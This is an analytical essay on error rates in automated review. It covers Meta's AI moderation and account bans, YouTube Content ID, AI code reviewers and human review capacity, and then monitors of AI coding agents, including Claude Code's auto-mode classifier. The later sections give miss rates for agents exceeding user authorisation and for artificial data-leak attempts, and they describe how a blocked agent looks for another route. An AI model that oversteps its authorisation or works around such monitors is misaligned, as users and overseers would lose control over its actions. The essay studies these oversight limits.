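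Replacing a person with a model doesn't by itself increase the number of decisions. If the model makes 13% fewer errors per decision, total errors rise only if the number of decisions grows by more than about 15% (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15).

Meta is also using the models to check more. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. So the added checks probably prevented some misses. But growth of 15% isn't much for a system expanding into new languages, where its error rate may not have been measured very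 carefully.

The nudity figure may also undercount violations. Meta said in March that it had started using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models remove the posts and label the samples, violations that the models can't recognise will be neither removed nor counted.

Meta's improvement was much larger than 13% in checks for sexual solicitation, where its AI "caught over two times more violating content than people did" and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If that rate is the share of removals that were wrong, removals could grow 2.5-fold before wrong removals increased. Meta's wording could mean that removals doubled, which is within that limit, or that they tripled, which exceeds it.

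### What the 13% leaves open

Meta hasn't said publicly what counts as an error in its comparison. It could mean false positives, misses or both. Suppose human reviewers and a model judge the same 1,000 posts, 300 of which break the rules:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 240 | 264 |
| Violating posts missed | 60 | 36 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 40 | 51 |
| All errors | 100 | 87 |

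The model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, as Meta says, but it also removes 28% more acceptable posts. Both of Meta's claims could therefore be true while wrongful removals rose, even if the number of posts checked stayed the same. If the 13% refers only to false positives, the model would instead wrongly remove about 35 posts, and both wrongful removals and missed violations would fall.

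Meta also hasn't said whether the people in the comparison were contractors making a first decision or experienced staff deciding appeals, or whether the models judged an ordinary mix of posts or only those that are easy to automate. An average may hide languages or kinds of violation in which the models do worse than people. The number of errors also depends on who decides which judgments were correct. Meta says that before deployment it compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a misunderstanding that those reviewers share with the model would not count as an error.

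Wallace cites an October report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which found that platforms have disclosed little about how automated moderation systems work or how they test them. Meta's record gives the clearest evidence of what happens when a platform checks less. In 2025 it ran fewer automated checks and required a higher confidence level before acting. Its false positives fell and violent content became somewhat more common, as expected when a detector flags fewer posts.

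The figures since then can't show whether cheaper checks raise the number of mistakes. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* reports removals, precision and false positives, but it counts mistakes by both software and human reviewers. Precision on Instagram rose as language models spread, and some of the rise may well be due to them. Measuring the effect of the lower price would require the number of decisions and false positives for each type of reviewer on comparable posts, and no company seems to publish such a series.

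### Bans and automated appeals

Users can lose their accounts after repeated wrongful removals of their posts. Meta wrongly removes at most about one post in 3,800, based on its 2025 figures and the assumption that people posted at least 200 billion items. At that maximum rate, someone who posts twice a week can expect a wrong removal about once every 36 years, while a business that posts ten times a day can expect roughly one a year. The true risk also varies greatly with what people post. Someone who teaches sex education, for example, posts far more material that resembles a violation than most users do.

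Meta lets users remove a first strike for a non-severe violation by completing a short course on the rules, and this cleared over two million strikes in three months of 2025. Nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule. The course reduces the harm of a false positive, but an innocent user still has to take it.

Appeals are especially important for bans. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into bans that users said were wrong. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers after Meta accused her of fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material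 after hackers had taken control of them. In a case like hers, software could classify the material correctly and still penalise an innocent person.

Meta's spokesman replied that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than staff, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the language models, but they show that automated bans were going wrong before the models arrived. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. That number is a sign of widespread frustration, but it can't be used to estimate wrongful bans, because some signers may never have lost an account and others may have deserved to.

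Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans, but some users' experiences cast doubt on that. On September 24, 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on The Canadian Press and CBC News, reports that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and told her she could not appeal again. A person could have looked at the case in those few minutes, but hardly with much care. Ault never learned which rule her Facebook account had broken, and only chatbots answered her. Meta pointed The Canadian Press to a support page and did not answer its questions directly.

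In 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, took its first case about an account ban. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* explains why the board agreed with Meta's ban of the account, which had posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But the board stressed that it was not endorsing Meta's general approach to bans. After receiving more than 750 public comments on the case, it said that users should get detailed reasons for a ban, including the part that automation played. It also asked companies to let users explain their appeals in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases.

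The same case involved a serious miss, because Meta did not promptly review either of the two threatening posts. It acted only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the board had upheld the ban, and said it would review the recommendations and respond later, according to Androguider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). The recommendations are not always binding.

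Some users already get fast human review. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors and denied bias. Wallace reports that Meta listed 17 measures for the court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

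Extending something like this to everyone would be expensive, but Meta could perhaps afford it. Its 2025 figures imply roughly two billion removals a year. If users appealed one in ten, and a person earning $20 an hour spent ten minutes on each appeal, the wages would come to about $650 million, or about 0.3% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The true cost would be higher, since reviewers need training and managers, and spammers would appeal in bulk if it gave them a chance of getting their posts back. Still, the estimate suggests that Meta's shortage of human review is largely a choice.

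### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares videos with recordings supplied by approved rightsholders, such as music labels and film studios. A match usually leads to a claim, which lets the rightsholder block the video or collect its advertising revenue. Van der Sar (2026) reports in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that claims rose by 14% to a record in 2025, although fewer rightsholders were eligible to use the system. Disputes remained rare, and uploaders won most of them.

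According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims that year and 1.13% of the claims people made by hand. Automated claims were about half as likely to be disputed, but there were about 2.2 billion of them, compared with 6.9 million manual ones, so they led to about 12 million disputes, roughly 150 times as many. Without automation, rightsholders would have made far fewer claims and much copying would have gone unnoticed. People may also handle the harder cases, such as parodies and reviews that quote a film, in which case the two rates are weak evidence of which method is more accurate.

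Uploaders won more than 65% of disputes, overturning nearly 8 million claims, or about 0.35% of all claims. YouTube treats the low number of disputes as a sign that the system works well, but uploaders may not notice a claim, may not understand copyright law well enough to challenge it, or may decide that a few cents of advertising revenue aren't worth the trouble. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds that creators lack the time and money to lobby YouTube and can't easily leave because it is "the only game in town".

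The procedure may further discourage uploaders from disputing claims. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a dispute goes to the claimant, who has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request the video's removal. An uploader who is in the right therefore has to persuade the other side and risks losing the video. If 1% of the undisputed claims in 2024 were wrong, that would be 22 million mistakes, almost three times the number of disputes that uploaders won.

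The outcomes of disputes are also unreliable evidence. If the claimant upholds the claim, YouTube counts the dispute as decided for the claimant, even though nobody neutral has reviewed it. If the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, the claim expires and the uploader wins, even if the video did infringe copyright. The 65% figure also doesn't apply to undisputed claims, because uploaders with a strong case are more likely to object.

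Counts of reversed decisions have the same weakness on other platforms. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 91% of them automatically, and reinstated just under 9 million after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. TikTok therefore reversed 4.4% of its removals, while about 10% of Facebook's removals in the same quarter were wrong. TikTok may be more accurate, but its figure counts only reinstated videos, while Meta has people examine a sample of its removals, which can reveal mistakes that nobody appealed (*Precision*, Meta, 2025). If 10% of TikTok's removals were also wrong, about 11 million acceptable videos would have stayed down that quarter.

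## Flags that need human attention: automated code review

Most automated code reviewers only leave comments, which have no effect until a developer reads them, checks whether they are right and decides what to do. Meta's software, by contrast, can remove a post without anyone looking at it. Producing a comment now costs around a dollar or less, but a developer may still need several minutes to verify it. If developers get many more comments but no more time to check them, false positives can cause them to miss real problems, as in the example of the police who received more bank reports than they could investigate.

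### When review capacity runs out

Naito writes the limit on human review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. Beyond that limit, reviewers must skip items or rush them, and either way they detect a smaller share of the faulty ones. If p is the share of items that are faulty and d is the share of those that reviewers detect, then V × p × (1 − d) faulty items get through.

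Suppose a software team has 200 hours a month for reviewing code changes and needs 12 minutes for each. Its developers submit 1,000 changes a month, which uses up the 200 hours. Of these changes, 2% are faulty, and reviewers detect 90% of the faults. The developers then adopt an AI tool that halves the share of faulty changes but triples the number of changes. Reviewers now have time for only a third of them, so the share of faults they detect drops to 30%:

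| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 30 |
| Detected | 18 | 9 |
| Undetected | 2 | 21 |

Ten times as many faults get through as before, but the team finds half as many, so a manager who looked only at the faults found would think quality had improved. Naito argues more generally that institutions can respond only to the errors they observe. Hiring helps for a while, but if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the problem by only 2.6 years.

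Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to patents, courts and peer review rather than code. The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices. When a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, which are less valid on average. Code differs from patents because automated tests catch some faults without using any reviewer's time, so the table probably overstates the danger for a team with good tests.

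### How extra comments can lead to more misses

The same limit applies to the comments themselves. Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 monthly changes contain a bug. An automated reviewer makes one broad judgment about each change. Developers have 40 hours a month to examine its comments, enough for 240 at ten minutes each. The team then switches to a better and cheaper reviewer that makes 20 specific judgments about each change. Of its 20,000 judgments, 100 concern a real bug, and the other 19,900 should not lead to a comment.

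| | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 2% |
| Correct comments | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong comments | 36 | 398 |
| Comments that developers examine | 96 of 96 | 240 of 478 |
| Bugs fixed | 60 | 40 |
| Bugs missed | 40 | 60 |

The new reviewer has half the false-positive rate and finds a third more bugs, but the team fixes a third fewer than before, and the number of false positives and the number of missed bugs both rise. Developers read only half of the comments, in no particular order, so they see only half of the correct ones.

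This result depends on how developers use their time. If they skimmed all 478 comments at five minutes each and recognised at least 60 of the 80 correct ones, they would do at least as well as before. If the reviewer put its most reliable comments first, developers might find nearly all 80 within the first 240. But if so many wrong comments made them stop reading altogether, they would miss all 100 bugs.

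Automated comments also direct developers' attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received reviews written by language models found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. They neither saved time nor felt more confident. Serious misses neither rose nor fell, whereas in the example they rise. The paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to close.

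### How an automated reviewer works

A developer who wants to change a program submits the change as a "pull request", also called a merge request or, in the Linux kernel, a patch. Colleagues read the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and comment on problems. Once they approve the change, someone merges it into the main code.

The simplest automated reviewer gives a language model the diff and asks it to find bugs. This is fast, but the model can't see whether another file depends on a line the change removes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that an early attempt produced a flood of vague suggestions, including advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged correct code as failing to meet its requirements, even when those requirements were clear.

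Newer automated reviewers can open other files and run code to check a possible problem before they comment. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. Given only the diff, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

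When Trębacz and colleagues varied the amount of computation the reviewer used, even a small amount was enough to find a large share of the serious bugs that earlier reviews had identified. More computation mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced false alarms. An organisation that economises on the model may therefore still catch most of the bugs but leave its developers with more wrong comments to sort through.

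### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's team wanted the reviewer to make comments for which this value is high:

chance it is correct × cost it saves − cost of verifying it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose verifying a comment takes ten minutes, and a wrong comment costs a further 20 minutes in distraction and lost trust. The comment is then worth making only if it is sufficiently likely to be correct:

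| Problem | Time saved if the comment is correct | Minimum chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that would affect customers | 10 hours | 5% |
| Ordinary bug | 1 hour | 38% |
| Typing error in a note | 2 minutes | none is high enough |

A reviewer's warnings about possible disasters can be worth raising when 19 out of 20 are wrong, but a comment on a typing error wastes time even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example of a typing error in a personal research notebook.

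The formula doesn't include the price of running the model. A cheaper model makes it affordable to look for more problems, but it doesn't make any individual comment more worth reading. The formula also applies to each comment separately. When developers can't read every comment, examining one means leaving another unread, so the minimum should be higher than in the table.

OpenAI accepted a lower detection rate in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy safeguard. They make the opposite choice for the automated checks they use in training, accepting more false alarms because no developer has to read each flag.

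As of October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex's cloud version. If it commented on 36% of all 100,000, and developers took ten minutes to deal with the comments on each pull request, they would spend 6,000 hours a day on them.

Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of those on pull requests written by people. Comments that led to no edit may still have been correct. An author may agree with a comment but postpone the fix, abandon the pull request or decide that a rare failure doesn't matter in a prototype, and some authors never read the comment. An author may also follow a wrong comment just to finish the review, so the share of comments that lead to an edit could be higher or lower than precision, the share that are correct.

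The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. Comments on Codex's code may be wrong more often, or people may care less about code they didn't write. The two groups of changes probably also differ in kind, a bias that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. They also report, without figures, that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, and they warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

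### Cloudflare's first month

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, divides each review among up to seven specialised models for areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating model then removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the source code and posts a single review. Small changes go to fewer models. A full review costs $1.68 on average, and a review of a trivial change costs 20 cents.

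Each specialist's instructions list what not to flag. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, because developers would quickly learn to ignore a reviewer that raised every speculative risk.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, reviewing each one again whenever its author updated it. It produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The models cost an average of $1.19 per review, or about $156,000 in total. If developers spent five minutes on each finding and their time cost $60 an hour, reading the findings would have cost about $800,000, so free models would have cut the combined cost by only about a sixth. The estimate for reading may be somewhat high, because an unfixed finding appears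 again in the next review and Cloudflare may have counted it more than once.

Unlike most automated reviewers, Cloudflare's can block a merge. It does so if it finds a critical problem, and approves changes with minor problems or none. A developer can force an approval by writing "break glass", which happened on 288 merge requests, or 0.6%. Most merge requests had no block to override, so this low rate isn't a false-positive rate. Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer lists 7,425 critical findings. If each had blocked a different merge request, developers would have overridden about 4% of the blocks. The true share could be higher, since one merge request can have several critical findings. But not every override indicates a false positive, because developers also use them for urgent fixes and outages.

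Cloudflare hasn't published the share of findings that were correct or the number of bugs its reviewers missed. It does say the system isn't a replacement for human review and struggles to detect effects on other systems and bugs that depend on exact timing.

### The Linux kernel debate

In March 2026 Roman Gushchin, an engineer at Google, launched Sashiko, which automatically reviews every patch sent to the Linux kernel's main mailing list. According to the launch message, quoted in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Stoakes, 2026), he had tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that developers fixed only after the faulty code had been merged. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, and Sashiko found 53% of them. The test shows that Sashiko can find bugs that people overlook, but not whether it is better than human reviewers, because the sample left out every bug that people had caught in time. Gushchin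 found false positives much harder to measure.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, soon proposed to accept patches only after their authors had resolved or refuted all the questions in Sashiko's reviews. He counted replies from authors whose patches the tool had reviewed. In 22 replies the author agreed that the patch needed changes, in two the author did not, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 authors hadn't answered.

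Lorenzo Stoakes, who also maintains memory-management code, objected that Morton had counted reviews in which at least one comment was right. In Stoakes's experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid. This is compatible with Morton's count of 22 out of 24 clear replies, or 92%. If a review has three comments and each independently has a 50% chance of being right, at least one is right in 87.5% of reviews.

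Stoakes was mostly worried about the work of checking Sashiko's comments. Some are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they are relevant, and running the tool again can produce new ones. He wrote that Sashiko "can just keep on generating this stuff indefinitely" while people have to decode it. He proposed that maintainers use it as an aid and consider only its most serious findings, if checking them doesn't take too long.

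Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to address every comment, but asked whether a reviewer that found every bug with, say, 20% false positives wouldn't be attractive. He also thought that an earlier set of prompts had avoided false positives but missed real problems as a result, though he had no hard data. In April, after a graphics developer also put Sashiko's hit rate at about half, Morton replied that avoiding new bugs mattered so much that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%".

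In terms of OpenAI's formula, Morton puts a very high value on the cost saved, and if that value is high enough, even 20% precision is worthwhile. Stoakes objects mainly on grounds of capacity, which the formula leaves out. However valuable the comments are, maintainers who already work 13-hour days can't examine them all, and any time spent on them would come out of their other reviews.

Even a correct comment can go to the wrong person. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) sorted 466 findings from 204 reviews of memory-management patches and found that about 9% concerned older bugs in the surrounding code. These findings were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A patch author who receives one of these reviews may feel obliged to deal with somebody else's bug. The analysis didn't assess whether the findings were correct.

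In May, two other maintainers gave almost opposite estimates of Sashiko's accuracy. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, put false positives at 80–90% and had stopped reading its reviews. Guenter Roeck replied that 80–90% of the comments he had seen were correct, and that he trusted them more than human reviews.

Sashiko is probably better at some kinds of code than others, since its prompts cover some parts of the kernel better, and the two maintainers may also differ on whether a correct but trivial comment counts as false. By Bayes's rule, a difference in how common bugs are could also make the same reviewer right 15% of the time in one part of the kernel and 85% in another. But the odds of a bug would have to differ by a factor of about 32, for example with a base rate of 1% in one part and almost 25% in the other, which seems unlikely.

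Whatever the true figure is, Kozlowski's reaction fits the danger described in the earlier example. A maintainer who stops reading the reviews misses the correct comments along with the wrong ones. On the Linux news site LWN, the commenter pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, recalled that the makers of Coverity, an older bug-finding tool, had warned of this decades ago. The developers of the ext4 file system introduced the reviews more gently, with only the patch's author and the maintainer receiving them. *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) reports that the developers found the false-positive rate low enough.

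### Whether wrong comments add bugs

A wrong comment could waste a developer's time, and it could also introduce a bug if the developer "fixes" correct code. Two LWN commenters disagreed about this risk, though neither offered measurements (Paf, 2026, *False positive identification rate*). The commenter iabervon argued that a tool doesn't improve the code if it catches half the bugs but leads developers to add twice as many. Paf called the worry overblown because, in Paf's experience, Sashiko was rarely wrong when it firmly called something a bug.

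The worry that wrong comments will create more bugs than correct ones fix seems serious only at low precision. Suppose every correct comment leads to one fixed bug. At a precision of 50%, there is one wrong comment for each correct one, so every wrong comment would have to create a new bug to cancel the benefit. At 15%, there are between five and six wrong comments for each correct one, so the benefit would be canceled if 18% of them created a bug. If developers acted on only half of the correct comments, that figure would drop to 9%.

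An experienced maintainer would rarely make so many bad changes, but Stoakes fears that newcomers will repeatedly rewrite their patches to satisfy comments that make no sense. AI agents that automatically act on review comments could have the same problem. A comment can also mislead developers when it identifies a real mistake. The developer calvinowens (2026) wrote in *Neat* that Sashiko had found a genuine mistake but suggested confusing solutions, and that he let them confuse him.

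Wrong comments can also have some benefit. calvinowens found that rejecting them was often a useful exercise, but admitted that someone under time pressure might disagree. pm215 considers them a pure loss, unlike a human reviewer's mistakes, because explaining a mistake to a human at least teaches that person something.

### More code, and less human review

AI also increases the amount of code that people have to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

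He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before and after they began using AI. At the level of use reached in April 2026, pull requests per developer were 1.8 times as high as before, and reversions were 1.4 times as high. The share of pull requests that were reverted therefore fell by about a fifth, even though the number of reversions rose. The rise in reversions is uncertain, however, because it was too small to distinguish from chance when developers who adopted AI were compared only with their colleagues in the same month.

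The number of reversions probably grew more for the company as a whole. It had more active developers than before, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell only slightly, so total reversions must have grown somewhat less than 3.1-fold, and probably more than doubled.

The company couldn't increase human review as quickly:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
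| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. They reviewed more changes in total, but the share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes had also grown substantially, there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. Reviewers wrote about as many comments as before and approved twice as many changes without comment.

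This is what Naito's constraint predicts when work outgrows capacity, but the expected drop in quality did not show up in the reversions. Automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or the earlier human reviews may have prevented few faults. There may also be faults that nobody has noticed. A reversion happens only when someone discovers a fault and chooses to undo the change, and developers may discover fewer faults in code they haven't read.

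Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones. But in the week after an AI-written change, developers' likelihood of submitting a bug fix rose about as much as their likelihood of submitting a new feature, so they were apparently busier in general rather than repairing AI's mistakes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that human review declined as signs of automated coding increased. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, including on changes with no trace of AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, but this may reflect who wrote the changes more than the use of AI, because the gap disappeared once the analysis properly weighted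 each contributor.

Automated reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of having too many changes to review. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Developers who used AI for review still had difficulty with the volume of changes. The interviews suggest that this is partly because overloaded teams are more likely to adopt AI review, so the survey can't show whether they would have been worse off without it.

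### Overload in other fields

Security analysts have had this problem for much longer. They call it "alert fatigue", and it happens when a monitoring system raises more alerts than people can handle. Ndichu and colleagues define it as starting when any of three measures exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the decline in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or look only at those the software rates as severe, so an attacker who knows this can hide among the alerts they ignore.

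Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what fatigue might do to people who approve the actions of AI agents. The reviewers in this study were simulated. Turan assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and varied the share that the software passed to the reviewer:

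| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to pass on | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, asking the reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about some. Turan states that this follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The percentages mean little, since nobody has measured how fast real reviewers tire of this task. The simulation is still useful for showing that a system's safety can depend as much on how many flags it raises as on how accurate they are.

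*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that monitors public-health data for outbreaks and reporting errors, abandoned their statistical alerts, which numbered in the tens of thousands a day. They looked through the data by intuition instead, guided by things like the news, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a set of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds.

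Delphi then replaced the alerts with a ranking. Software scores up to five million data points a day by how far they differ from what reviewers would expect, and reviewers start at the top and stop when the remaining items no longer seem worth checking. In a three-month trial, they worked 54 times as fast by the group's measure of efficiency. Delphi had only three reviewers, and the people who built the system also evaluated it, so the exact figure may not carry over to other organisations. But the overload could end without reducing the number of automated checks, because reviewers no longer had to handle a separate alert for every unusual value.

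Software teams can also use cheap checks to filter the flags from other checks. Static analysers, which search code for bugs without running it, are known for raising false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on alarms from a company's code, and the best method sorted real bugs from false alarms with 93–94% accuracy. This could replace at least one round of manual review at much lower cost. However, the filter can't find bugs that the analyser missed, and it may discard some that the analyser found. If 100 of 1,000 alarms were real, a filter with 94% accuracy would make 60 mistakes. Its accuracy would be the same whether it sent developers 60 false alarms or discarded 60 real bugs.

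## Many checks on one task: monitors of AI agents

A payment or a pull request is a single item to review, even when a reviewer judges it against twenty criteria, but an AI agent's task contains many items. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. To fix one bug, it may search the code, open a dozen files, edit three of them, run the tests and start again if one still fails. A monitor that judges every action in a task lasting several hours can make hundreds of checks.

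The person who set the task notices whether the agent finishes without being wrongly stopped, rather than the false-positive rate per action. Every check makes such a finish less likely.

### How false positives add up

If a monitor wrongly flags each acceptable action with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n acceptable actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

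Anthropic has published a false-positive rate of 0.4% for the monitor in its coding agent. At that rate, a task with 200 acceptable actions has a 55% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.996^200).

| Checked actions in the task | 0.04% per action | 0.4% per action | 4% per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 200 | 8% | 55% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 98% | over 99% |

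To keep interruptions to 5% of 200-action tasks, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.026% per action, one-sixteenth of 0.4%.

Real errors tend to cluster. For example, a monitor that treats an unusual file name as suspicious may flag every action that touches the file. In 1,000 tasks with 200 actions each, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action produces about 800 false positives. If they are independent, they affect about 550 tasks. If they always come in groups of four within the same task, they affect at most 200 tasks, so fewer people have to deal with them.

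Raghav (2026) measured this effect in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. In simulated episodes, one agent held a secret it had been told to keep, and another agent kept asking for it. A small classifier read the first agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and tried to predict before each call to the model whether that call would reveal the secret. Raghav set the classifier's threshold to flag 5% of calls in harmless episodes. Episodes in which the agent always refused had a median of 23 calls, so if the errors had been independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags clustered in some episodes.

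The review workload depends on the 5% if a flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but the 59% matters more if a flag stops the agent. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold. Only about one in twenty refusing episodes then had a flag, but the classifier caught just 21% of leaking calls, down from 82%.

Other monitors that judge a task step by step have had the same problem. In tests for *AgentForesight* (2026), GPT-4.1 raised an alarm on 86% of safe runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 69%. An error rate of about 9% per step is enough to cause a false alarm in 86% of runs with 20 independent steps. A small model trained for the job raised an alarm on only 2.4% of safe runs, so the problem can be greatly reduced.

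Small differences in accuracy per step become large ones over a whole task, so using a weak monitor to save money is risky. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had models check written reasoning one step at a time. With Claude Fable 5 as the monitor, 97% of the acceptable reasoning passed without a flag, compared with only 18% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The monitors also missed more errors on average when checking step by step (42%) than when reading the whole text at once (38%), though the two conditions differed in several respects.

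### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. In "auto mode" a classifier decides instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, and by November 12 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

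Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. The agent may read and search files without a check because neither action can change anything. It may also edit files inside the project folder, where users can review the changes later. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites.

It works in two stages. In the first, a language model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it says to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and on artificial attempts to send confidential data elsewhere:

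| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Real overstepping missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage stops about 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, and the second then releases about 810 of those. Without the second stage, a task with 200 checked actions would have 17 false positives on average. But the second stage also releases some harmful actions, which raises the miss rate for real overstepping about 2.6-fold. That miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

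The false positives usually do little harm. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to continue, so the 55% chance of a false positive is mostly a chance of a retry. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or stops if there is no user to ask. If errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen, and twenty would take about 5,000 checked actions. Clustering makes wrongful halts more likely than that, because a blocked agent may well try something similar next.

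Refusals alone don't show how well the classifier works. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". However, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a refusal even if every refusal were a mistake.

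### Testers and classifier on the same commands

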